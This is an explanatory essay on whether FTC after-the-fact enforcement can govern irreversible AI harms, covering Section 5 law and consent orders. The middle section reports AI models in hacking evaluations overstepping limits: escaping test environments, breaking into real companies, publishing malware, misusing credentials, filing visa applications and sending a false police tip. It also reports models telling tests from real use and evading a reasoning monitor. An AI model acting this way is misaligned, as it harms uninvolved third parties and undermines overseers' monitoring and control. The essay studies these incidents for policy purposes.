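# Can after-the-fact, case-by-case enforcement govern AI harms that may be irreversible?

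## Acting before harm and acting after it

Governments can control a dangerous activity through ex ante regulation or ex post enforcement. Ex ante regulation means rules, approvals or inspections that apply before harm occurs. Ex post enforcement means investigations, lawsuits and penalties that follow a suspected violation or harm. In the United States, for example, a manufacturer may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the trial results and approved it. This ex ante review also delays good medicines, and some patients die waiting for them. Fraud law works ex post. Honest sellers can advertise a used car without anyone's permission, but if an advertisement lies about the mileage, prosecutors usually act after a buyer has lost money.

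The United States has no general regulator for AI safety. Harms from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) fall largely to agencies and courts that take one case at a time. The main example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers over risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*).

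Ex post enforcement can follow a violation but still come before any harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) lists three ways of getting a developer to take care: a mandate to follow certain safety practices, a penalty for ignoring the mandate, and damages in court if someone gets hurt. Under the second, a developer that skips a required test can be fined well before anyone is hurt. The threat of enforcement can work even earlier, since a company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it. Case-by-case enforcement can therefore act in time, but it comes too late when the violation and the injury happen together, or when nobody notices the violation until the injury.

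There are also good reasons to wait for the facts. Regulators of a fast-moving technology have to keep revising their rules before the harms appear, and they usually know less about the technology than the companies do. A court can look back at one set of events and decide what adequate care would have been. Van der Merwe and colleagues make this case for lawsuits, though they would choose regulation if they could have only one. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) criticizes research on responsible AI for putting most of its effort into prevention, through risk classifications and audits, and leaving open who pays, and how, when prevention fails. Tran also argues that some harms emerge only once people use a system, and that no prior assessment will reliably catch them.

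### The FTC, its cases and its rules

Congress created the FTC in 1914. The agency protects competition and consumers, and it applies the same general law to AI companies as to landlords and grocery apps. It has limited or no authority over banks, insurers, nonprofits and some transport and telephone companies. For most of its history, a president could remove a commissioner only for cause. That ended in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Trump had lawfully fired Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter without cause, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The agency's priorities will probably now follow the White House's more closely.

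Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

The words "likely to cause" mean that, on paper, the FTC can act before anyone is harmed. In an overview of its powers, the agency adds that it may ask a federal court for an injunction against anyone who "is violating, or is about to violate" a law it enforces (FTC, 2025). It does need reason to believe that a particular company is breaking the law or about to, and someone has to supply the evidence for that.

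The FTC can apply Section 5 by deciding cases or by writing rules. In December 2025, for example, it announced a settlement with Greystar, the country's largest owner and manager of rental housing, which it had accused of advertising rents that left out mandatory fees. Greystar agreed to pay $24 million, including $23 million to consumers, and to advertise the full price from then on. The settlement order binds Greystar, while a possible rule on rental fees, which the FTC has begun working on, would bind every landlord it covered, including those the agency had never investigated.

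The two routes also differ in what a company risks the first time it misbehaves. In an ordinary Section 5 case, a company owes a civil penalty, a fine paid to the government, for breaching the order, not for the conduct that led to it. Other companies that do the same thing generally face a complaint of their own. But if the FTC litigates a case to a final decision instead of settling, it can seek penalties from other companies that knew of the decision and did the same thing anyway. Under a rule, a company that knew or should have known that the rule forbade its conduct owes a penalty for the first violation. Once the FTC shows that a company broke the rule, it also does not have to show again that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, as the textbook publisher Lumen Learning explains.

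Rules of this sort are slow to make. Before it starts, the FTC must have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent", and it must then hold hearings with limited rights of cross-examination. The prevalence requirement still allows rules about frontier AI, because a practice such as careless testing could be common long before it led to disaster, but it is hard to meet when only one or two developers create the danger. Current officials also have little appetite for broad rules. Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, gave a personal view in a March 2026 speech, *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (Mufarrige, 2026). Mufarrige opposed sweeping rules and objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". Mufarrige accepted narrow rules that rest on strong empirical evidence,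 but there is little such evidence for a harm that has never happened.

The FTC does act before harm in one area, merger review. Since the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size have had to notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait. If officials want more information, they issue a "second request", which extends the wait. Closing the deal during the wait is illegal. The usual justification is that companies are hard to separate once they have combined their staff and assets. The FTC has no such waiting period for training or releasing an AI model. Whether some authority should have one is a question about licensing, which bars an activity until a public authority has approved it.

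### What counts as irreversible

Irreversible harm here means harm that no later payment, order or repair can undo at any feasible cost. The definition is narrow because every loss is irreversible in the trivial sense that the past can't be changed. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of an afternoon spent on tennis instead of work. Sunstein also observes that reversal is usually a matter of degree. People can restore a lost forest if they will pay for it and wait, but sometimes the cost is prohibitive, and some losses, such as a death, can't be reversed at any price. Because the definition depends on what is feasible, the boundary can move as repair gets cheaper.

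An irreversible harm can be minor, like the loss of a wisdom tooth. A plaintiff who asks an American court to freeze a situation before trial must show that "irreparable harm" is likely, and on Sunstein's account the harm must be serious as well as irreparable. Sunstein's earlier *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes one precautionary principle for irreversible harm and another for catastrophic harm. The hard cases for AI are those where both principles apply.

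Very large harms can still be compensated. Amazon's 2025 settlement with the FTC over subscriptions came to $2.5 billion, including more than $1.5 billion for consumers, whose losses were financial and could be repaid. AI cases of this type have so far been small. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, the tool was right 53.2% of the time on non-academic writing in the company's own tests, about as good as chance. A refund restores most of a buyer's loss. The FTC has also sued Air AI, which sold "conversational AI" as a replacement for customer service staff, and alleges that customers did not recover what they had paid.

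Harm that takes years to repair is also easily mistaken for irreversible harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who prompt a model to write a sophisticated computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines around the world. The cleanup might take years and cost more than the developer owns, but technicians could wipe or replace the machines. Tran, using a scheme from Louis Pauly, sorts risks by their complexity and, separately, by how long response and compensation take. Nuclear accidents are among the slow ones, but insurers and governments have arrangements to pay for them. The worm scenario was hypothetical in 2024, and damage to millions of machines still is. But CBS News notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have each reported that AI agents got out of testing environments and carried out cyberattacks.

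Leaked private data is a borderline case of irreversible harm. The FTC accused Apitor, a maker of robot toys, of letting a third party in China collect children's personal information without their parents' consent. A robot toy is not frontier AI, but data can leak from either in the same way. The recipient can promise to delete the data, and may even do so, but copies are easy to make and no court can inspect every disk. Sunstein allows for such cases in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2017), where a loss also counts as irreparable if the available remedy is inadequate, or perhaps if outsiders can never know whether it is adequate.

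Copied model weights are a clearer case. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" after a release, and says users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. Developers often release weights deliberately, as Meta has done with versions of its Llama models, so an irreversible act is already routine in the industry. People fear that such a release will lead to grave harm, such as a mass-casualty attack planned with a model whose safeguards someone has removed.

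Deaths have also occurred. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. More recently, families have sued OpenAI and Character Technologies, alleging that conversations with chatbots contributed to suicides. The families have to prove that causal link. Damages may support surviving relatives, but they cannot undo a death. An AI catastrophe that kills thousands is feared but has not happened.

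A lasting loss of human control over AI systems is the extreme case of irreversible harm, since it might remove the people and institutions who would do the repairing. The evidence for this risk is indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that capabilities that could undermine control have improved in tests, and that some models can tell a test from real use. It also concludes that there is not yet enough evidence to determine reliably whether today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into a loss of control. The escapes from test environments fall short of a lasting loss, because people lost control only of particular agents and only for a time.

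Precaution can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein notes that measures against climate change may increase reliance on nuclear power, which carries permanent dangers, and that money spent on pollution controls cannot be recovered. If regulators delay a model that would have helped to find a treatment, the patients who die in the meantime cannot be compensated, any more than people killed in an accident can. The irreversibility of a harm is a reason to examine it closely beforehand, but it is not enough to decide what anyone should do.

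### The five steps of acting afterwards

An authority that acts after the fact must complete five steps before it controls anything. In FTC cases, the steps are roughly as follows.

1. Detect. Someone notices a possible violation and the agency investigates, normally in private. In consumer cases it can issue a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents, answers or testimony that comes before any charge.
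2. Charge. If the commissioners have reason to believe that a company has broken the law or is breaking it, they may issue a complaint or go to court.
3. Order. The company either settles, accepting duties in a consent order, usually without admitting wrongdoing, or contests the complaint before an administrative judge, then the full Commission, then a court of appeals.
4. Secure compliance. The FTC states that it monitors all its orders. To collect a civil penalty for a breach, though, it needs a federal court.
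5. Repair or deter. Victims get their money back, or other companies see what happened and take more care. After a contested case in its own tribunal, the FTC can seek money for consumers only when the appeals are over, and it must show that a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

After-the-fact enforcement is workable for a false accuracy claim, even if it takes years, because the first offense does little harm. Some buyers lose the price of a subscription, the agency learns of it, an order stops the advertisement, and refunds can make up much of the loss.

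What the sequence achieves is much less clear when it begins with a death, or with dangerous model weights on thousands of private computers. An order can still govern what the company does next, and a penalty can still hurt it. But neither can undo the harm that started the case, and deterrence would have had to work before the case existed. Which of the five steps fail when nobody can undo the first serious harm?

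## How an AI failure becomes an FTC case

An FTC case starts when someone notices a problem, and the agency has little control over that. In 2026, AI models broke into outside companies' systems during testing. The public learned of the break-ins mainly because the developers searched their own records and published what they found. One developer discovered a break-in about seven months after it happened.

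### The incidents and who noticed them

OpenAI was the first to disclose such an incident, announcing on July 21 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the announcement led the company to check its own tests. Staff began the review on July 23 and stopped all cybersecurity testing that day. By July 24 they had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April.

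All three incidents happened in exercises that measure how well a model can hack a simulated target. The instructions told Anthropic's Claude models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the software, including one at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped once it identified the target as real.

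Anthropic began notifying the three organizations on July 27. It could reach two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything.

The July search also missed a case. In September Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Staff found the records in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

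Milder incidents came out later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website and notes that some cases involved government sites. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the details. A model under test filed 20 visa applications on the State Department's live website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had processed none of them when reviewers found the activity. A different model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up homicide report. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact, which seems fair, but the August applications came after the company published its July findings.

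| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | August | September 9 |
| Three other Claude models enter outside systems | From April | July 24 | July 30 |
| First visa application | May | By early October | October 9 |
| Nineteen more visa applications | August | By early October | October 9 |

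In one case an outsider, the UK government's AI Security Institute, detected the failure by testing Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. The institute published its report on August 4. It could see the problem because it was running the model itself, and the FTC has no comparable testing role.

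These delays did limited damage because a company can replace stolen credentials. They would matter far more if the harm were irreversible. Anthropic found no sign that a model had copied itself out of a test, but if one had leaked its own weights in January, the copies would have circulated for about seven months before anyone at the company knew. An agency that acted on the day of disclosure would still have been too late.

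Better monitoring should shorten the gap. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behavior seen in the incidents. A monitor that checks a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model had concluded that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted that conclusion. There may also be failures that nobody has found. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as concluding from the filter lapse that there was an increased likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us".

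The FTC depends on complaints, tips, press reports, other agencies and companies' own disclosures to learn of AI failures. It can also order companies to report on their practices, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In 2025 it ordered seven providers of consumer chatbots to explain how they measured, tested and monitored harm to children and teenagers. Such orders can reveal problems early if officials know what to ask. An order about teenagers and chatbots, for example, would not have revealed an open internet connection in a hacking test.

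It is also unclear when a laboratory's own staff have to report an incident. Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic in a follow-up letter for its internal rules on when staff must escalate an incident to leadership and report it to the government and the people affected. The White House has since demanded immediate notice of incidents.

### From a private inquiry to testimony under oath

FTC investigations are normally private, so outsiders may never hear how one ended. In 2023 the Washington Post reported that the agency was looking into OpenAI's data security, and the FTC declined to discuss it with CIO Dive. The 2026 investigation is unusual because the agency confirmed it, on September 30, before charging anyone. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, noted that technology leaders had signed a self-regulation accord at the White House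 the day before.

The break-ins may not have prompted the investigation. CBS News says only that it opened in the summer, so the FTC may have started before OpenAI's announcement in July. The visa applications can't have prompted it, because Anthropic did not report them until October, but they could still become evidence.

On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI, an agency spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Their contents are known only from an unnamed source, described as familiar with the matter in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks about security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. This mix suggests that the FTC is keeping both of its main legal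 theories open. Evidence of poor safeguards would support a charge of unfairness, and marketing that did not match the safeguards would support a charge of deception.

The FTC can issue a compulsory demand for information fairly easily. It needs reason to believe that the recipient may have material relevant to a possible violation, and the recipient need not be a suspect. The commissioners pass a resolution authorizing compulsory demands on a given topic, and one of them signs each demand. The demand must state the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply. A company can ask the commissioners to narrow or withdraw a demand. If they refuse and the company still doesn't comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce it. More often, lawyers for the two sides negotiate which files the company will hand over and by when.

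The law restricts what the FTC can disclose from the material it collects, which protects trade secrets and companies that turn out to have done nothing wrong. But it also means that another laboratory with the same flaw in its tests learns nothing from the investigation until the FTC files a public complaint or announces a settlement. So far, other developers have learned more from Anthropic's own reports than from the FTC.

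The FTC may also question outside evaluators. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) names METR as part of the investigation, and Curi's source expected third-party AI organizations to receive demands later. METR would be a well-informed witness because its agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts and allows employees to share confidential information with it. Laboratories may be less open with an evaluator if they expect the FTC to question it afterwards.

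The FTC followed with demands for testimony on October 26. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports, citing an FTC spokesperson, that Anthropic executives received them, along with people at other AI companies whom the spokesperson did not name. Witnesses answer under oath and can bring a lawyer. The FTC does not have to prove bad intent to show deception or unfairness, so testimony mainly serves to fill in what the documents leave out, such as which precautions staff considered and what they told Irregular about internet access.

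The choice of Anthropic has raised the question of whether politics is involved. The company was pitching its stock market listing to investors that same day, and had warned in its filing that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and since June the president has been able to remove commissioners at will. A more innocent explanation is that Anthropic has published long accounts of its own failures, which gave investigators plenty to ask about. That would also be worrying, because a laboratory that sees candor followed by subpoenas has a reason to search its logs less thoroughly, and so far the system has relied on those searches.

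### Deception: safety claims that turn out to be false

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The test covers omissions as well as claims, and the FTC does not have to show that anyone was hurt or misled on purpose. The FTC has used this test for decades against companies that broke their own privacy promises, and it would work the same way for a safety promise. If a developer advertised that independent experts had tested a model before release when none had, the FTC would have a straightforward case. A group of state attorneys general relied on a similar idea when they sued OpenAI on October 14.

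The laboratories have published many claims that the FTC could check. On a page of voluntary commitments, for example, Anthropic states that it tests its models for deception and potential misuse and has worked with outside evaluators, including METR and the UK institute. The 2026 incidents do not show this to be false, because they happened during tests. Anthropic has conceded that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, but a company that promises to test keeps that promise even if the tests miss something. To be deceptive, the claim would have to be stronger, for instance that testing had shown a model to be safe.

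A risk rating is closer to that sort of claim. In February Anthropic published a report that rated the risk from its models as "very low". It later changed the rating for that period to "low", The Next Web reports, because the original assessment had not considered the platforms where contractors chat with its models. Revising an estimate doesn't by itself make it deceptive, but the FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim when it makes the claim. The FTC could argue that Anthropic had no such basis for a rating that left out part of its operations.

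Materiality would be the weak point of that argument. The FTC presumes that an express claim in an advertisement matters to buyers, but hardly anyone subscribes to a chatbot because of the difference between "low" and "very low" in a technical report, though a bank choosing an AI supplier might care about it.

Anthropic's first explanation of the break-ins raises a similar issue. In July the company described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to train the model to behave as intended. In September it retracted part of that explanation. It now thought the models had been biased toward concluding that the internet was simulated, and that its own claims about what Claude believed had been too strong. Customers had a milder account for about six weeks. But Anthropic had warned in the July report that it was describing its current understanding,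 and it corrected the report voluntarily. Punishing the company for this would mostly encourage companies to publish later and say less.

Claims about products give the FTC a stronger basis for a case. The July report also said that the safeguards on Anthropic's released models would have blocked the behavior. That claim is specific and checkable, and it would matter to a business deciding whether to let an AI agent into its systems. Anthropic tested it and found that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have stopped the three main incidents. A separate filter, used in its coding product, would have stopped two of the three. So the claim largely held up. If it had been false, the FTC could have acted before any customer suffered a break-in.

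Deception law is most useful for irreversible harm because a company violates it as soon as it makes a misleading claim. But a developer that says nothing about safety is much harder to charge with deception than one that publishes detailed promises, even if the silent developer's models are more dangerous. The organizations that Claude attacked also had not relied on anything Anthropic said and, as far as the incidents show, had no dealings with it.

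### Unfairness: injury to people who bought nothing

Unfairness is the more natural charge for a break-in because it doesn't require the company to have made a claim. The FTC must show that a practice caused, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

The practice here would be running hacking tests without checking that the models were cut off from the internet. Tests with open connections ran from at least January until July, so a defense lawyer's objection that the misconfiguration was an accident, not a practice, would seem weak. The objection that Section 5 covers commerce, not laboratory work, also seems weak, because the tests served to prepare commercial products and damaged outside businesses over the internet.

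It would be harder to show substantial injury to consumers. The FTC often treats small businesses as consumers, so the direct victims may count, but the clearest consumers are the users of the company that Opus 4.7 attacked. Anthropic's September review found that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. If the records were sensitive, or if the company could not restore them, the injury might be substantial. If the data went no further than Anthropic's own logs, a court might find little injury. The evidence of injury from the visa applications looks weaker still. They took up space on a government website, and perhaps some officials' time, but the State Department isn't a consumer. False applications could make real applicants wait longer, but officials had not processed any of these.

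The FTC can bring an unfairness case even if the people harmed were not the company's customers. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld such a case against Neovi, whose website let people create checks. Fraudsters had used it to draw on the bank accounts of people who had never dealt with Neovi. The court also rejected the argument that only the fraudsters had caused the injury. The same reasoning could help the FTC if Anthropic blamed Irregular for the open connection. It would help less with the British tests, because a foreign government ran those and chose to allow internet access.

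The other two elements favor the FTC. People whose data was in another company's database could not have avoided an attack by a model they had never heard of. Anthropic might point out that the breached systems were poorly secured, but those people had no control over that. As for benefits, testing whether a model can hack is valuable, and an order that discouraged it would make everyone less safe. The FTC would answer that the harm should be weighed against the cost of the missing precautions. Anthropic's July report supports the agency's argument because it lists checks of the internet connection and live monitoring among the measures that could have prevented the incidents, and adds that some of the fixes may be simple.

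OpenAI may be in a stronger position than Anthropic on precautions. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw, whereas Claude went through a connection that was already open. It is harder to call a company careless for missing an unknown flaw, unless it ignored signs of trouble. But OpenAI may be in a weaker position on damage, because its models reached Hugging Face, which many other developers use.

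### How probable is "likely"?

The difficulties grow when no injury has happened yet, because lawyers disagree about how much proof the words "likely to cause" require.

On the stricter view, the FTC must show that harm is probable, with evidence about the specific product. The argument is that almost any general-purpose tool could hurt someone, so an agency that may act on mere possibilities can condemn whatever it dislikes. Companies could not know in advance what was forbidden, and regulators would give too little weight to the benefits of new products and too much to imagined disasters. Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's consumer protection work, has argued along these lines, as did the agency when it canceled its order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool. The courts have given this view some support. In 2017 a federal judge in California dismissed an unfairness claim against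 D-Link, a maker of routers and cameras with alleged security flaws, because the FTC had not identified anyone whose data had been exposed.

On the broader view, the FTC can act before anyone is harmed. Congress wrote "causes or is likely to cause", and the second half would be pointless if the FTC always had to wait for a victim. In a 2015 case about data breaches at the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court accepted that conduct can be unfair before any injury occurs. The FTC's 1980 policy statement excludes speculative harm but includes a significant risk of concrete harm.

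The important dispute for catastrophic risks is over LabMD, a medical laboratory that left a file with data on about 9,300 patients exposed on a file-sharing network. The FTC could not identify a patient who had suffered identity theft. The commissioners ruled in 2016 that a practice can be unfair even if injury is improbable, as long as the injury would be large. Later that year an appeals court put the ruling on hold and doubted this reading of "likely", since in ordinary English something with a low likelihood is not likely. In 2018 the court threw out the FTC's order because it was too vague, and left the meaning of "likely" unsettled.

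Suppose that one practice has a 90% chance of causing $10 million in losses, and another has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion. The expected loss (probability times the size of the loss) is $9 million for the first and $1 billion for the second. The FTC could act against only the first practice under the appeals court's reading, but against both under the commissioners' reading. Many of the feared AI catastrophes resemble the second case, and nobody can reliably estimate their probability.

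The stricter reading fits the word better, and a court today would probably adopt it. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute, and the FTC's present leadership seems unlikely to push for the broader reading. Under the stricter one, the FTC could still bring cases built on good evidence. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the break-ins in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The FTC could use results like these to argue that injury is likely whenever such a model runs with an open connection. It would also need evidence that connections are often left open. Anthropic warns, too, that behavior in a simulation may not match behavior in the real world.

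If an unfairness claim fails for lack of an injury, a deception claim may still succeed. The judge in the D-Link case let the FTC go ahead with some of its claims that the company had misled buyers about security.

### Closing the case, settling or suing

After gathering evidence, the investigators recommend a course of action to the commissioners, who vote to close the investigation, accept a settlement or authorize a complaint. Closing the investigation is a real possibility here because the injury is so uncertain.

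The companies' prompt repairs will affect where the FTC can sue, if it does. In 2019 an appeals court held, in a case against the drug company Shire ViroPharma, that a past violation isn't enough for the FTC to seek an injunction in federal court. The FTC would therefore need evidence that more break-ins were coming, but Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests within a day of starting its review, and EconoTimes reports that it has since switched off some live web access in its evaluations. The FTC's own tribunal can hear cases about past conduct, but that route is slow. An investigation of this size can easily take more than a year before anyone files a complaint, and by September Anthropic was already comparing Mythos 5 with its successors.

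A settlement would therefore suit both sides. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and a company selling shares to the public has good reason to want to end that uncertainty. The FTC would avoid testing its reading of "likely" in court. It usually can't collect a civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5 in any case, so it would mainly gain a consent order from a settlement.

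## How consent orders are written, checked and cancelled

A consent order works much like ex ante regulation for the company that signs it, because its duties last for years and apply before any further harm occurs. But the FTC normally gets an order only after something has gone wrong, and later commissioners can cancel it.

### From draft complaint to final order

The FTC's case against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, began in the usual way, with staff of the Bureau of Consumer Protection drafting a complaint and showing it to the company. A draft gives the two sides a basis for negotiation because the company can see what it would face if it refused to settle. Rytr signed an agreement without admitting or denying the allegations.

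The commissioners accepted the agreement provisionally and published it with the complaint on September 25, 2024. The FTC then invited anyone to comment by November 4 in a notice, *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), published in the government's official journal. Commissioners can revise or abandon a settlement after reading the comments, but they seldom do. They made Rytr's order final on December 16, by three votes to two.

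The final text, the FTC's *Decision and Order*, prohibited Rytr only from advertising or selling any service dedicated to, or promoted for, generating customer reviews or testimonials. The other clauses are standard. Rytr had to give its managers a copy and collect signed receipts, file a sworn compliance report after a year, and keep certain records for five years. The order did not provide for an outside assessor, but FTC staff could demand documents on ten days' notice, interview willing employees, and pose as customers.

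The order was to last 20 years, the usual term. If the government sued over a breach, the 20 years would start again from the date of the lawsuit. Twenty years is a long time in AI. An order drafted 20 years ago would predate the first iPhone.

### Inside the 2020 Facebook order

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) is far more elaborate. It replaced a 2012 order that the government said Facebook had broken, and it accompanied a $5 billion penalty. A federal judge approved the settlement on April 23, 2020, and the FTC issued the new order four days later, over two dissents.

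Several clauses ban or require specific conduct. Facebook may not misrepresent how it protects users' information, for example by overstating how much control users have over it. It must get a user's express consent before sharing information more widely than the user's settings allow. It may not target advertisements with phone numbers that users supplied only to secure their accounts. It must also scan its systems for passwords stored in readable form, and generally erase deleted material from its servers within 120 days. Clauses like these are fairly easy to enforce, because an investigator with access to the systems can check, for example, whether a phone number reached the advertising database.

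The longest clause covers Facebook's privacy program. At least once a year, the company must write down the risks to users' information, adopt safeguards against them and test whether the safeguards work. It must also review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch. If a product poses a material risk, staff must list any safeguards they knew about but did not adopt, and explain why. If the product later causes harm, investigators can see what the company knew beforehand. But Facebook's own staff decide whether the safeguards are good enough for launch, and the FTC can object only afterwards.

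Facebook must report an incident to the FTC within 30 days of confirming that an outside party probably misused the data of 500 or more users. It must then send updates every 30 days until it has finished investigating and fixing the problem.

The board is also responsible for all this. A privacy committee of independent directors must meet at least four times a year and, at least once a quarter, talk to the outside assessor without management in the room. Shareholders can remove a committee member for good-faith privacy work only by a two-thirds vote. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, controlled a majority of the votes at the time, but less than two-thirds.

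Every quarter, Zuckerberg, as chief executive, and the compliance officers must also certify that the privacy program meets the order's requirements in all material respects, and that they know of no material failure that the company has neither corrected nor disclosed. Once a year they must certify compliance with the whole order. They may rely on their own knowledge, written summaries and statements from the responsible staff, so the chief executive can honestly sign if nobody has told him about a problem. The clause probably has most of its effect on lower-ranking employees, who have to sign their own statements before the chief executive will sign his.

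The record-keeping clause requires Facebook to keep any document that casts doubt on its compliance, as well as consumer complaints and the material used in each outside assessment. FTC staff can demand sworn reports and testimony on 14 days' notice. These powers are broad, but the agency has to decide to use them, and it is small compared with the companies it supervises. The assessor therefore does most of the routine checking.

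### Assessors who checked the company's own story

The FTC's orders against Google in 2011 and Facebook in 2012 required an independent professional to assess each company's privacy program every two years. Agency officials called these assessments audits. Gray (2018) read the published versions for *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* and found them "woefully inadequate".

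The problem came from the type of review that Google and Facebook had chosen, which accountants call an attestation. The company's management states what its program does and picks the criteria for judging it, and the assessor then looks for evidence that the statement is true. Gray quotes a security specialist who compared a similar certificate to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. Such a review can also be circular, because the assessor may certify that the program is reasonable based on management's own assertion that it is.

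The Google assessments covered seven points, such as whether the company had a written privacy program, staff to run it and a process for assessing risks. The assessor could count these as met after finding, for example, that Google had published a privacy policy and trained some employees. The redacted 2012 assessment covered everything from search to YouTube in 22 pages. Gray uses passwords to illustrate a more thorough check. An assessor might confirm that company policy demands strong passwords, whereas an auditor would try to set a weak one and see whether the system accepted it.

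According to Gray, the assessments also seemed not to trace where personal data went inside the company or after it left, or to compare the company's conduct with promises that executives had made outside the official privacy policy. Google's first assessment did not mention the FTC's case over Google's tracking of Safari users, even though the assessment covered the same period.

Some of the missing material may have been under the heavy redactions, and Gray called the study a work in progress. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Gray had worked at the FTC and by then worked for DuckDuckGo, a competitor of Google in search. The main criticism does not depend on the redacted passages, because the assessors' own published wording shows that they relied on management's assertions.

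Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the personal data of as many as 87 million Facebook users through a quiz app. The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy program for the two years ending in February 2017, a period in which Facebook knew the data had been taken. PwC concluded that the privacy controls were working with "sufficient effectiveness", according to the Associated Press' *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks* (2018). The public saw a redacted copy of the assessment only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, filed a freedom of information request (EPIC (2018)).

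PwC may have tested exactly what its contract covered. But checking whether Facebook followed its own procedures wouldn't necessarily reveal what an outside developer did with data after collecting it. That was the most important risk, yet the FTC had a favorable report from an independent expert.

The 2020 order deals with several of these weaknesses. An FTC official must approve the assessor. The assessor may not base any finding mainly on management's word, and must identify gaps in the program, describe the evidence and explain why it is sufficient. Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor, who may not withhold documents from the FTC by claiming that they are confidential or privileged. Facebook must also send every assessment to the FTC, whereas under many older orders a company sent only the first and kept the rest in case the agency asked for them.

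Facebook still selects the assessor, though, and still passes the finished report to the FTC, whereas Gray had suggested that assessors report directly to the agency. The company may also withhold material from the assessor if it has a reasonable claim of legal privilege. Protti (2021), Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, wrote in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the agreement had already improved "virtually every aspect" of the company's approach to privacy. This is weak evidence of success because it comes from a Facebook executive, but it does suggest that the new order required real work.

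### LabMD and the cost of a vague order

Even a good assessor can't make an order work if it doesn't specify what the company must do. The FTC's order against LabMD, the medical laboratory that had exposed its patients' data, had this problem. It required LabMD to maintain a data security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. In 2018 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, threw the order out.

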